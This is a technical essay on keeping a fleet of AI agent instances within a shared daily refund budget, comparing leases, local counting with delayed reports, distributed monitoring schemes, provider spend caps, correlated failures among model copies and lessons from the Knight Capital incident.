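With *D* at $6,000, two gateways could each take a lease of up to $4,050, and ten could each take about $490. For 200 instances, the maximum is $70, which covers only one refund, so every refund would need its own request to the ledger. A gateway that renews before its lease is empty holds more than the formula assumes and needs a smaller lease.

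### Choosing the size in practice

Rockset, a database company, used leases to reduce the load on a central counter. According to Rockset's *How We Improved the Concurrency and Scalability of Our Redis Rate Limiting* (2021), every rate-limit check had required a call to Redis, and the Redis processors were close to full load. Rockset changed its servers so that each reserves a batch of tokens and uses them locally. This cut the Redis connections for these checks by 96%.

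Rockset set each batch to a thousandth of the limit. The shop couldn't use the same fraction, because the saving depends on how many actions a batch covers, and a thousandth of its $10,000 limit is $10, less than one refund. Rockset also warns that servers can starve each other once the number of servers times the batch size exceeds the limit, which can happen when a system adds servers automatically.

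Several requests on one server can also find the batch empty at the same moment. If five requests need 20 tokens each, and each one fetches a batch of 100, the server takes 500 tokens when it needs only 100. Rockset lets one request fetch the batch while the others wait. The sample code printed in Rockset's post has the expiry test backwards, so it would use saved tokens only after they had expired.

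A fixed lease size is rarely right all day. Rockset suggested, but had not yet tried, asking for 1.5 times as much after a server uses up a batch and half as much after it wastes one. For a cumulative limit, leases should also shrink as the budget runs out. Suppose the shop's ledger grants a tenth of the remaining pool each time, rounded down to a multiple of $50 but never less than $50. The first lease is $1,000. When $5,400 remains in the pool, a lease is $500, and below $1,000 every refund needs its own grant. The servers therefore need to coordinate closely only when the limit is near. Paying out the full $10,000 takes 43 grants instead of 200, and an ordinary day takes about ten.

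Shrinking new leases doesn't reduce the ones already issued. A gateway that took $1,000 in the morning and then went idle may still hold $950 in the evening. If its lease expires after ten minutes and it returns the money, the other gateway has to reject refunds for at most ten minutes, and an instance that retries later can still issue the refund.

Amazon's DynamoDB moved from fixed shares to leases to limit each table's throughput. It originally divided a table's allowance equally among the sections that stored its data, so if a table had four sections and an allowance of 3,200 writes a second, each section got 800. A busy section could refuse requests while others had spare capacity, and customers bought more throughput than they needed. Now a central service tracks the whole table's usage, and the routers that receive requests hold short-lived allowances, which they top up every few seconds.

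DynamoDB's central servers keep their counts only in memory. They can restart without disrupting the database because they rebuild the counts from the routers' requests. This is reasonable for a rate limit, where an error affects only a few seconds of traffic. But if the shop's ledger lost its record of the day's leases, it could hand out the same $10,000 again.

### Borrowing unused budget

Waiting for leases to expire is slow when one region is busy and another is idle. *Samya* (Maiyya, Ahmad et al., 2021) describes a system that moves unused budget between regions before it is needed. Each site forecasts its demand for the next few minutes. If the forecast exceeds its remaining budget, the site starts a round in which the sites report what they have and what they need, then divide the spare budget by a fixed rule.

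The team tested Samya with a limit of 5,000 virtual machines across five regions, each starting with 1,000. The requests came from a real record of demand on Microsoft's cloud, replayed at 60 times the original speed. Samya completed 16 to 18 times as many transactions as two databases that copied every update to a majority of sites. Nine out of ten requests took at most 1.4 ms, compared with 127 ms for the faster of the two databases. The advantage was smaller for the slowest 1% of requests, which took at least 65 ms, compared with 276 ms.

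When each site had to manage with its original share of the budget, the system refused about 14% of transactions. When sites could transfer budget to each other, throughput was only about 4% lower than with no limit. Samya completed about 1.4 times as many transactions with forecasts as without them.

The test also compared two ways of borrowing. In the first, a site collected reports from a majority of the sites and evened out their balances. In the second, it stopped as soon as it had found enough for its own needs. The second method left several sites close to empty, so they soon had to borrow as well, and the same workload required 792 rounds of borrowing instead of 208. Sites that take part in a round hold back customers' requests until it ends, so the extra rounds made the system slower.

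Leases make it harder to find the fleet's total spending. Samya has to query every site for the total, which a central counter holds in one place. In the test, Samya was faster than the comparison database only when at least about 35% of requests were updates. A shop that wants a live display of the day's refunds should build it from the gateways' regular reports, though it will be slightly out of date.

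The shop would probably gain less from borrowing than Samya did. In Samya's test, the regions were in different time zones and their demand peaked at different hours, so one region usually had budget to spare when another needed it. Customers also returned budget whenever they deleted a virtual machine. At the shop, by contrast, a refund uses up its $50 for the rest of the day, so there is less left to borrow as total refunds approach the limit.

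## Counting locally and reporting later

A gateway with a budget lease has to stop when the lease runs out, even if most of the fleet's budget is unused. Many rate limiters drop this rule and let each gateway allow actions immediately, count them, and report the count a moment later. No action waits for a message, and no budget is held unused by one gateway while another needs it, but the fleet can exceed its limit. The overshoot depends mainly on how fast the fleet acts and how long the gateways wait between reports.

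### The reporting loop

API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances*, a guide to a gateway product, describes a typical version. Each gateway keeps a local count and a cached figure for the room left under the shared limit. It then repeats three steps:

1. When a request arrives, the gateway subtracts its local count from the cached figure. If any room is left, it allows the request and adds one to the local count.
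2. Every *s* seconds, it adds the local count to the shared total in Redis, in one atomic operation, and starts again from zero.
3. Redis returns the room that is now left, and the gateway caches this figure.

The shared total eventually includes every action, but each decision relies on a figure that may be *s* seconds old. A gateway knows about its own actions, so it can miss only those of the other *N* − 1. If each gateway allows *r* actions a second, the overshoot is about

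(*N* − 1) × *r* × *s*.

To see why, suppose all the gateways report at the same moments, and *R* actions remain under the limit at the last report before it is reached. Until the next report, each gateway allows *R* or *r* × *s* actions, whichever is smaller. The overshoot is *N* × min(*R*, *rs*) − *R*, which is largest when *R* = *rs* and then equals the formula. If the reports are evenly staggered instead, the overshoot is (*N* − 1) × *r* × *s* whatever the limit is, provided the budget lasts longer than the first round of reports.

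In the shop's burst, each of the 200 instances issues one $50 refund every 10 seconds. If the instances do the counting, the formula gives $995 for every second between reports. The table compares this with the result for two gateways that each handle half the fleet.

| Reporting interval | Overshoot, 200 instances counting | Overshoot, two gateways counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | about $100 | $50 |
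| 1 minute | about $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 minutes | about $600,000 | $300,000 |

The figures for the longer intervals are upper bounds, because the burst can use up the whole budget before any instance reports. If the burst starts just after a report showing all $10,000 unspent, the 200 instances exceed the budget by $50,000 with one-minute reports and by $590,000 with ten-minute reports.

Having a hundred times as many counters only doubles the overshoot, because the fleet's total speed is the same in both columns, but it multiplies the number of reports. At an interval of 0.1 seconds, 200 instances send 2,000 reports a second to account for 20 refunds, which a central counter could track with 40 updates. The instances send fewer than 40 messages a second only if they report less often than every five seconds, and at that interval the overshoot is about $5,000. Local counting saves work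 only where each counter handles many actions between reports, so it suits a busy gateway much better than a single agent.

The formula also assumes a steady rate. If a burst reaches every gateway within one interval while the budget is unspent, each gateway can use the whole limit, and API7 advises customers to plan for the limit multiplied by the number of gateways.

### Making the limit firm again

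Capping each gateway's speed can make this loose limit strict. Suppose no gateway may allow more than *m* actions in any period of *s* seconds. Consider the last report after which a gateway still appeared to have room under the limit and allowed more actions. Those actions fit within that room, and each other gateway can have added at most *m* actions that the report did not include. The fleet can therefore exceed the limit by at most (*N* − 1) × *m* actions, regardless of their timing.

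The shop could let each of its two gateways issue at most ten refunds in any minute, with a report every minute. The fleet could then overshoot by at most $500. If the gateways treat $9,500 as the limit, the fleet never exceeds $10,000, and no refund has to wait for approval from the central count. However, the gateways may wrongly refuse up to $500 in refunds near the limit, and customers face delays if more than ten refunds a minute reach one gateway. The guarantee holds only if every report arrives on time.

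### A test with two gateways

API7 tested the loop with two gateways that together received 800 requests a second and reported every 0.2 seconds. The formula predicts an overshoot of 1 × 400 × 0.2 = 80 requests. With a limit of 500 requests a second, the gateways let through about 579 in every one-second window. With a limit of 1,000 requests per ten seconds, they let through 1,085 to 1,087.

A step-by-step count gives almost the same result for the smaller limit. Suppose gateway A reports at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds into the window, and gateway B reports 0.1 seconds after each of A's reports. At 0.6 seconds, A has allowed 240 requests and B's latest report was 200, so A can allow 60 more. At 0.7 seconds, B raises the shared total to 520, which is over the limit, and stops at 280. A has not yet received the new total, so it allows its remaining 60 requests and stops at 300, bringing the combined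 total to 580.

The fleet exceeds either limit by about 80 requests, which is 16% of 500 but only about 8% of 1,000. Loose counting therefore exceeds a limit by a smaller percentage when the limit is large compared with the number of requests the fleet makes in one interval.

These tests used fixed windows, which reset the count to zero at every boundary, so the same excess recurred in every window. API7 repeated them with a sliding window, which counts part of the previous window's actions against the current one. Under the limit of 1,000, the first window still overshot by 8.2%, but later windows offset the excess and the whole run ended only 0.2% over. Under the limit of 500 a second, the gateways stayed about 10% below the limit because updated counts reached them too late for them to use freed capacity. API7 recommends a reporting interval of at most about 5% of the window.

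Other products share less data or share it later. According to LiteLLM's *Proxy*, several instances of that gateway need a common Redis store to share their rate-limit counts. For spending, LiteLLM also documents an optional setup in which the instances put their updates in a Redis queue. One instance at a time takes a lock, adds up the queued updates and writes the result to the database. This limits how many instances write at once, but any check that reads the database misses updates still in the queue. The drift between such instances follows the same formula, with *s* as the time an update takes to reach the total that the check reads.

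Unkey, a rate-limiting service, shares refusals between its regions but not counts. This works when an attacker floods one region, because that region reaches the limit and notifies the others. But traffic spread across several regions can exceed the total limit before any one region refuses a request, and a fleet whose instances all react to the same event would produce such traffic. Unkey's engineers have postponed the remedy, which is to report each region's count periodically and add up the counts.

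### Sharing a traffic rate

Raghavan and colleagues removed the central store as well. Each of their limiters measures the traffic that reaches it, smooths out short fluctuations, and sends its figures to a few randomly chosen limiters, which pass them on. They designed two ways to use these figures to limit traffic.

Under global random drop, every limiter adds up the estimated demand *D* at all the limiters. If *D* exceeds the limit *L*, the limiter drops each packet with probability

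(*D* − *L*)/*D*.

If 125 megabits a second arrive under a limit of 100, every limiter drops a fifth of its packets. The total then averages 100 megabits a second, and no limiter needs a fixed share.

Flow proportional share gives each limiter a share of *L* and adjusts the shares as demand changes. It relies on TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. A TCP sender speeds up until packets get lost and then slows down, so one connection can fill a limiter's share just as ten can. The volume of traffic is therefore a poor measure of demand. When traffic fills a limiter's share, the limiter divides that share by the speed of its fastest connection to get the number of full-speed connections it is effectively serving. If one limiter serves three such connections and another serves seven, they get 30% and 70% of *L*.

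The team tested up to 490 limiters with a joint limit of 50 megabits a second. Global random drop failed to hold the limit with more than 50 limiters because it depends on up-to-date arrival rates, which change quickly. Flow proportional share still held the limit with 490 because it depends on the number of connections, which changes more slowly.

The limiters probably used more bandwidth to communicate than the paper's headline figure suggests. Raghavan and colleagues put the total for all 490 limiters at 1.4 megabits a second, or less than 3% of the limit. But each limiter sent a 48-byte update to three others 20 times a second, which is 23 kilobits a second, as the paper's introduction also states. For 490 limiters, that comes to about 11 megabits a second, or 23% of the limit. The lower total seems to come from counting bytes as bits.

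Neither method suits the shop's daily total. Global random drop needs a target rate, and $10,000 a day averages out to one refund every 432 seconds. During the burst, it would refuse all but one in 8,640 refunds, chosen at random, even if the whole budget were unspent. Flow proportional share lets each limiter calculate its own share from reports that may be out of date, so the shares can briefly add up to more than the limit. In a test with ten web servers across North America, it moved capacity to the four busiest servers as intended, but traffic occasionally rose above the limit. A network can absorb brief excess traffic, but every excess refund adds to the day's total. An agent also lacks TCP's mechanism for slowing down after a loss, so it may retry immediately after a refusal.

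### Databricks' redesign

The data company Databricks moved from a central check to local counting when customers began sending far more traffic to models on its platform. ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* describes the change, based on details that Databricks engineers published. In the old design, a gateway called a rate-limit service, which called a single Redis server. Both calls had to finish before a request could proceed, and in one cloud the 99th-percentile network delay between services was 10–20 ms.

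Databricks first moved the counts from Redis into the memory of the rate-limit servers, with each server responsible for some of the limits. It then changed the clients so that requests no longer wait for a call to the server. Clients now allow requests by default and count what they allow and reject. About every 100 ms, a background process sends these counts to the server, which replies with the limits to start enforcing, how long to enforce them, and the share of requests to reject. The slowest checks now take roughly a tenth as long.

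The engineers considered letting clients fetch blocks of capacity in advance, as with leases, but decided against it because of awkward cases at start-up, at expiry and when a block runs out. They also rejected checking only a sample of requests because it works badly for small limits.

Databricks wanted to keep usage from exceeding each limit by more than about 5%. At first, the server had clients reject the fraction (*D* − *L*)/*D* of their requests, the same formula as in global random drop, on the assumption that the next second would resemble the last. Databricks also gave clients a local limiter that stopped extreme spikes without waiting for the server.

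The company later switched to token buckets whose balance can go below zero, so it no longer needed the rejection formula. Suppose a customer may make 100 requests a second and makes 150 in the first second. The balance falls to −50, and the bucket has to refill for half a second before it allows more requests, which brings the customer's average back to 100 a second.

A negative balance deducts an overshoot from future budget, which works well if the budget refills within seconds. The shop's budget refills by $10,000 a day. If one-minute reports let the burst overshoot by $60,000, the balance would take six days to recover. No customer could get a refund during that time, and the shop would still have lost the $60,000. ByteByteGo likewise concludes that a company would need another design if each request over the limit cost real money.

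### Reporting more often as the budget runs out

Counters that report at a fixed interval send many reports in the morning, when the limit is far away, and too few when it is close. Reporting after a certain amount of spending can work better.

Suppose *k* gateways share a limit of *τ*. Their total can't reach *τ* until at least one of them has used *τ*/*k*, so none of them needs to report before then. *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012), a set of slides, begins with a method based on this fact. When one gateway reaches *τ*/*k*, a coordinator collects every gateway's count, divides what is left of the limit by *k* and starts again. But a single busy gateway can trigger every collection, so the number of messages grows with *k*² × log(*τ*/*k*).

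In the scheme from 2008 that Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, proposed, the coordinator waits for *k* signals before it contacts anybody. In round *i*, counting from zero, each gateway sends a signal whenever it has spent another

*tᵢ* = *τ* / (2^(*i*+1) × *k*).

After *k* signals, the coordinator sends all the gateways a message to halve this step, and the next round begins. Each round's signals account for half of the budget that earlier rounds left. A gateway's unreported spending is less than one step, so the unreported spending of all *k* gateways is less than *k* × *tᵢ*, and the true total stays below *τ* throughout the round.

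With two gateways and a limit of $10,000, the first step is $2,500. Once the coordinator has received two signals, they account for $5,000 and the step falls to $1,250. The step halves again after each further round, and after six rounds the signals account for about $9,844. The step is then smaller than a refund, so the gateways report each of the last few refunds separately. Each round takes two signals and two replies, so six rounds take 24 messages. An ordinary day with $6,000 of refunds takes at most four messages. If each gateway reported every minute, the two would send 2,880 messages a day.

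If the coordinator may raise the alarm when a fraction *ε* of the limit is still unspent, the scheme needs about log₂(1/*ε*) rounds. With up to 2*k* short messages per round, its total communication is proportional to

*k* × log(1/*ε*).

The size of the limit doesn't appear in this expression, so for the same relative accuracy, a $1 million budget takes no more messages than a $10,000 budget. Cormode and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can do much better.

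The scheme depends on each gateway handling many actions. If the shop's 200 instances did the counting themselves, the first step would be $25, half the amount of a refund, so they would have to report every refund from the start.

It also assumes that messages arrive immediately. A gateway keeps issuing refunds while its signal travels, so if the final signal and the returning stop order take 100 ms in total, the burst overshoots by about $100. The gateways could prevent this by pausing after each step until the coordinator answers, but each step would then be a lease.

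Random reporting can reduce the traffic further when there are very many counters. *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer, 2025) studies the related problem of keeping a running total that is always accurate to within a fraction *ε*. The number of messages must grow in proportion to the number of counters, *k*, without randomness, but randomness can reduce this growth to √*k* as long as *ε* is at most 1/√*k*. For 10,000 counters and an error of 1%, this reduces the number of messages by a factor of up to about 100, ignoring constant factors.

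In their protocol, the coordinator collects an exact count *n*₀ at the start of each round. Every counter then reports each new action with a small probability *p*, and after *B* reports the coordinator estimates the total as *n*₀ + *B*/*p*. An earlier protocol estimated how many actions each counter had handled since its last report. Cohen and colleagues found that anyone who can see that estimate can inflate it by sending actions through one counter until the estimate changes, then switching to the next. In a fleet, that would cause false refusals. The new protocol resists the attack because its estimate doesn't depend on which counter handles an action.

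### Spend caps at model providers and clouds

Companies that sell models and cloud services also count usage first and act on it later, because it takes time to turn usage into a price. Some of their controls only send a warning. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue after an alert but fail once a hard limit is reached. Older advice can be misleading. For example, the forum post *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes earlier wording under which OpenAI's project budgets sent alerts but never stopped requests.

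| Control | At the set amount | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification, requests continue | not stated |
| OpenAI hard limit | Requests fail | "not instantaneous", no figure |
| Anthropic spend limit | Requests fail | not stated |
| Google AI Studio project cap | Blocks use of the Gemini API | about 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses new requests | not instant, no figure |

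*Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced the AI Studio cap for Google's Gemini models. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* quotes Google's warning that customers pay for any spending over the cap during the delay. It also mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys.

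The cloud-wide version acts on estimated costs. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes this as much faster than waiting for actual costs, which usually appear on the bill within a day. IT Brief UK reports that Google intends this cap to take effect within minutes for AI services. Requests already under way still finish, and Google bills any spending above the cap as usual. The estimate uses list prices, so a customer with a discount can reach the cap before their real costs do. Each cap covers one service in one project, so it can't limit the total spending of a fleet that uses several services or projects.

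A delay in reporting usage is different from a delay in enforcing a limit. Anthropic states that usage and cost data typically appear to customers within five minutes of a request, but it gives no such figure for its spend limits. If a company builds its own alarm from usage data, the alarm is subject to the reporting delay, which InfoQ put at a day for costs on Amazon's cloud.

If a cap relies on a central bill, the fleet overshoots it by roughly its total spending rate multiplied by the billing delay, plus the cost of requests already under way. Suppose each of the shop's 200 instances makes a $0.05 model call every ten seconds, so the fleet spends $1 a second. A ten-minute delay then adds $600, six times the shop's $100 daily limit for model calls. At the rate of the runaway loop in the Mandiant report, ten minutes would add more than $8,000. Google recommends setting the budget slightly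 below the true limit, but a slight margin covers the overshoot only if the fleet spends slowly.

These caps also apply to calendar months. A monthly cap of $3,000 works out to $100 a day, but the same fleet could spend it all in 50 minutes.

A company's own gateway can react sooner because every response passes through it. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that checks a developer's spending before each request, then prices the response from its token counts and adds the cost to the total. This cuts the delay from several minutes to one response. Calls already in progress can still push spending over the cap, and the caps apply to each developer separately, even if an administrator sets them for a group or the whole organisation.

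A provider's cap is still useful as a second limit because it can catch calls that bypass the company's gateway. Administrators should check what the cap covers, because Anthropic warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents hosted by Anthropic. It says the organisation-wide limit includes those sessions.

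## When many instances act at once

Suppose the shop's two gateways count locally and report every minute. On an ordinary day, the fleet stays $4,000 under its limit. Once a year, the burst starts just after midnight, when the whole budget is unspent. Each gateway pays out $10,000 in 20 seconds, before it receives the other's report, and the fleet exceeds its limit by $10,000. Averaged over the year, the overshoot is $27 a day, or 0.3% of the limit. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the fleet exceeds its limit by 100% on one day and stays under it on the others.

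Instances of one agent share a model, a prompt, tools and data, so they are more likely than unrelated web users to make the same mistake at the same time. Averages work better for ordinary web traffic, because users mostly act independently and one user's busy moments tend to be offset by another's quiet ones.

### What can move a whole fleet

One wrong document can lead many instances to make the same mistake. If a shop's returns policy mistakenly grants a refund for every late parcel, every instance that reads it will pay, and no single conversation will look unusual. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) names corrupted search indexes, shared monitoring data and common tool backends as sources of such failures. It adds that having agents debate each other doesn't help when they all read the same faulty evidence. An update to the model, the prompt or a tool can have the same effect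 as a wrong document.

Schedules also make instances act at the same time. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent shifts the start of each scheduled task so that many tasks don't call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. A daily budget makes this problem worse if it resets at midnight, when the fleet's nightly jobs also start.

A failing service can turn steady work into a burst. Refunds pile up while the payment provider is down, and all the waiting instances retry when it recovers. Events outside the organisation can also cause bursts, such as the supplier's price alert in Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents.

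### How correlation widens the total

Suppose each of *N* instances acts with probability *p* in some period, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one instance's action reveals nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always act together. Each instance contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the fleet's total. Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance is therefore

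*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For the shop, take periods of 24 minutes and a 1% chance that an instance issues a refund in each. The 200 instances then issue two refunds per period on average, or 120 a day. Correlation doesn't change this average, but it changes the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average:

| Correlation *ρ* | 200 instances (average 2) | 2,000 instances (average 20) |
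|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 63 |
| 1 | 20 | 199 |

When instances act independently, the standard deviation falls from 70% of the average to 22% as the fleet grows, so a larger fleet is more predictable. With a correlation of 0.1 between instances, the standard deviation stays at about three times the average however large the fleet becomes.

Even the standard deviation can understate the risk. Suppose a shared trigger makes all 200 instances act in about one period in 1,000, and in every other period each instance independently has a 0.9% chance of acting. The correlation is then 0.1 and the standard deviation is 6.4. An engineer who allowed for three standard deviations above the average would plan for 21 refunds in a period, but about every two and a half weeks the instances would issue 200. The shop also can't rely on its own logs to estimate the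 correlation, since it would seem close to zero in a month with no shared trigger.

### A burst on an unspent budget

Reservations and leases keep their guarantees in a burst, because neither relies on actions being spread out in time. Local counting has no such protection. If each of *N* counters starts with the whole limit *L* in its cache, spends *v* a second and reports every *s* seconds, the fleet can pay out

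*N* × min(*L*, *v* × *s*)

before any counter learns about the others. The worst case is *N* times the limit. The shop's two gateways reach it whenever they report less often than every 20 seconds. If all 200 instances did their own counting, they would reach $2,000,000 with reports more than 33 minutes apart, the same total as with a full cap for each instance.

API7 measured an overshoot of roughly 8% to 16% with two gateways under steady traffic. A sudden burst on a fresh budget could take the same two gateways 100% over the limit, and a sliding window would not prevent it.

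### How alike copies behave

The best evidence so far on the size of *ρ* in a real fleet comes from small experiments. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks, including the application of a refund policy, to two instances of one small model from Mistral. Ordinary code, not another model, scored the results. The instances failed 39% and 37% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed the same task about 15% of the time, but this happened 36% of the time. Of the tasks that at least one instance failed, both failed 90%. The correlation between their failures was 0.92, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the *ρ* in the variance formula.

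The second instance received the first one's output, so some errors may have passed from one to the other. But in a smaller test where the instances never saw each other's work, the overlap was still about 83%. A bigger problem is that both instances always had the same task, whereas the shop's instances handle different customers, and a complaint that confuses one never reaches the others. A correlation near 0.9 is a reasonable warning of what could happen if every instance applied the same wrong policy, but it isn't a sound estimate for ordinary days.

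Copies can also act together when none of them has made an error. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put copies of a model in groups of four. Each copy decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the target was for a third of the group to take part. When all four saw the same random identifier, the average participation rate stayed close to the target, but all four made the same choice in 91% of groups with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, compared with 19% if they had chosen independently, and in 88% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 22%. The models were apparently treating the identifier as a number and comparing it with a threshold.

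The group's score was the squared distance from the target, so when the average rate is right, the average score equals the variance. With a shared identifier, the average score was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would give, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between the copies' choices. When each copy had its own random identifier, the score was close to the independent value. Differences between customers' complaints might similarly make a fleet's decisions more independent, until some shared input outweighs them.

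Unique identifiers don't always help, however. When the four had different identifiers that were created in the same millisecond and so began with the same digits, over 90% of the copies took part instead of a third.

A third experiment is closer to what happens after a refusal. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send one job each to two simulated servers, one that could take six jobs a round and one that could take two. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller server, which accepted two, and the remaining eight all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. When the counts were hidden, the rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again,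 and the jobs finished sooner.

In later rounds of the study, when the nine remaining agents had just learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure, four of the five models sent nearly every request to that server and left the other idle. The researchers tested telling agents running two of the models how many others were competing, but this didn't spread the requests out. The simulations were short and the copies often had identical prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how often a deployed fleet would synchronise. They do show that a shared status report can cause synchronisation, and a display of the remaining budget is also a shared status report.

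Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* that the format of a shared-state report can affect whether agents synchronize. Their agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. Numerical summaries synchronized every group of GPT agents, while histograms synchronized none. With Claude and a stronger pull between the agents, the results were reversed.

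Failures in a fleet with several different models would probably be less correlated, but not independent. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one of their two instances with another vendor's model, the overlap in failures fell from 90% to 79%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

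Kim and colleagues tested different models on exam questions, rather than copies of one model taking actions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in software, where programs written by different coding agents in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Shared budgets can also fail without any burst. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinating agent with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one of four settings, 4 to 16 agents shared an overnight budget of model tokens that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate.

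The cause was mostly poor coordination. Agents spent tokens on jobs that never finished, and many agents in larger teams never acted. In teams of Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with 16. A fleet can therefore stay within its limit and still waste most of its budget. These results are not evidence of synchronised spending, however, and the agents had different users with different goals, unlike the shop's instances.

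### Knight Capital, 2012

In the best-documented failure of this kind, which involved no language models, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

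Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the market. An old function in the router originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, and in 2005 moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting the old code. In July 2012 the firm installed new software on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one. The new software reused the switch that had activated the old function, so when trading opened, the eighth server ran the old code, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete.

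Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Several checks were running, but each saw only part of the problem:

- The checks ahead of the router saw 212 ordinary customer orders.
- A price check rejected orders too far from the market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.
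- Another part of the order system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router.
- The main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades. It relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high.

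No check compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit could stop an order. On average, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second. Instead, staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses.

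The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 already required better controls. A broker with direct market access must check each order against cumulative limits, using controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over preset credit or capital thresholds. It must also have controls against duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size, judged one by one or "over a short period of time". Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. It paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

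### A rate cap beneath the daily limit

The shop could copy the rule's short-term check by capping refunds at 30 in any 60 minutes. If the 120 refunds of an ordinary day arrive at random over eight working hours, the cap would delay a customer on fewer than one day in 50. The burst would use up the hour's allowance in 1.5 seconds. If somebody noticed within the hour, the shop would lose $1,500 instead of $10,000. Otherwise, the fleet would take six hours to reach its daily limit.

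The hourly cap adds almost no delay if the refund service checks the hourly and daily counts in the same atomic step. It still helps even if the gateways only report their counts to each other every minute. Each of two gateways could then use the full hourly cap before receiving the other's report, so the burst on a fresh budget would cost $3,000 in its first hour instead of $20,000.

The hourly cap introduces a new kind of false refusal, because many customers can also act at once. The recall of a defective product might bring 100 justified requests in an hour, and the cap would refuse 70 of them even though the daily limit had room. A person should be able to raise the cap quickly, which is much safer than raising the daily limit because the daily limit still applies.

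### Random delays

A program that retries after a failure usually waits longer each time, for instance by doubling the wait. If all instances follow the same schedule, they still retry at the same time, so engineers add a random amount of time, called jitter, to each wait.

In Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025, the service that failed was one that checks quotas. According to Google's report, a copy of which Ventrata posted on its status page, the service's restarting tasks overloaded the database they depended on because they lacked randomised waiting times. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region. A fleet's central counter could be overloaded in the same way if every gateway reconnected at once.

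Jitter can also reduce overshoot. Suppose the payment provider recovers from a failure when $5,000 of the shop's budget is left and each of the 200 instances has one refund waiting. If they all act at once, two gateways that count locally each approve 100 refunds, because each gateway's own count leaves enough budget for them, and the fleet exceeds the limit by $5,000. If the refunds are spread at random over ten minutes and the gateways report every minute, the overshoot is about $500.

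But jitter doesn't reduce the number of actions. In the shop's burst, where every instance keeps issuing refunds, a random delay of a few seconds changes the order of the refunds but not their total.

The delay should come from code, not from the model. When Ezaki and colleagues told copies with a shared identifier to choose at random and independently, the groups were still unanimous 61% and 69% of the time. When each copy was given its own random number to follow, the models followed it in all 768 decisions. In the experiment with two servers, private numbers without instructions spread out the requests of two models but had little or no effect on two others. The delay must also differ between instances. In Anthropic's desktop software, each scheduled task has a fixed delay of a few minutes. This spreads out different tasks, but 200 instances with the same delay would still start together.

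### Releasing changes in stages

If the shop gives a new prompt to ten instances first, a faulty prompt can cause at most $50 a second in payouts instead of $1,000. The shop can also give those ten their own budget, say $500, so that a fault can't use up the other instances' money. It then needs to watch the ten closely and long enough to notice a problem before it extends the change to the other 190.

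A staged rollout can only catch faults that are triggered during the rollout. Knight installed its software over several days, but the fault had no effect on the market until customers' orders arrived with the reused switch set. Google likewise released the code behind its outage region by region, but that code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). When such a change came two weeks later, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds.

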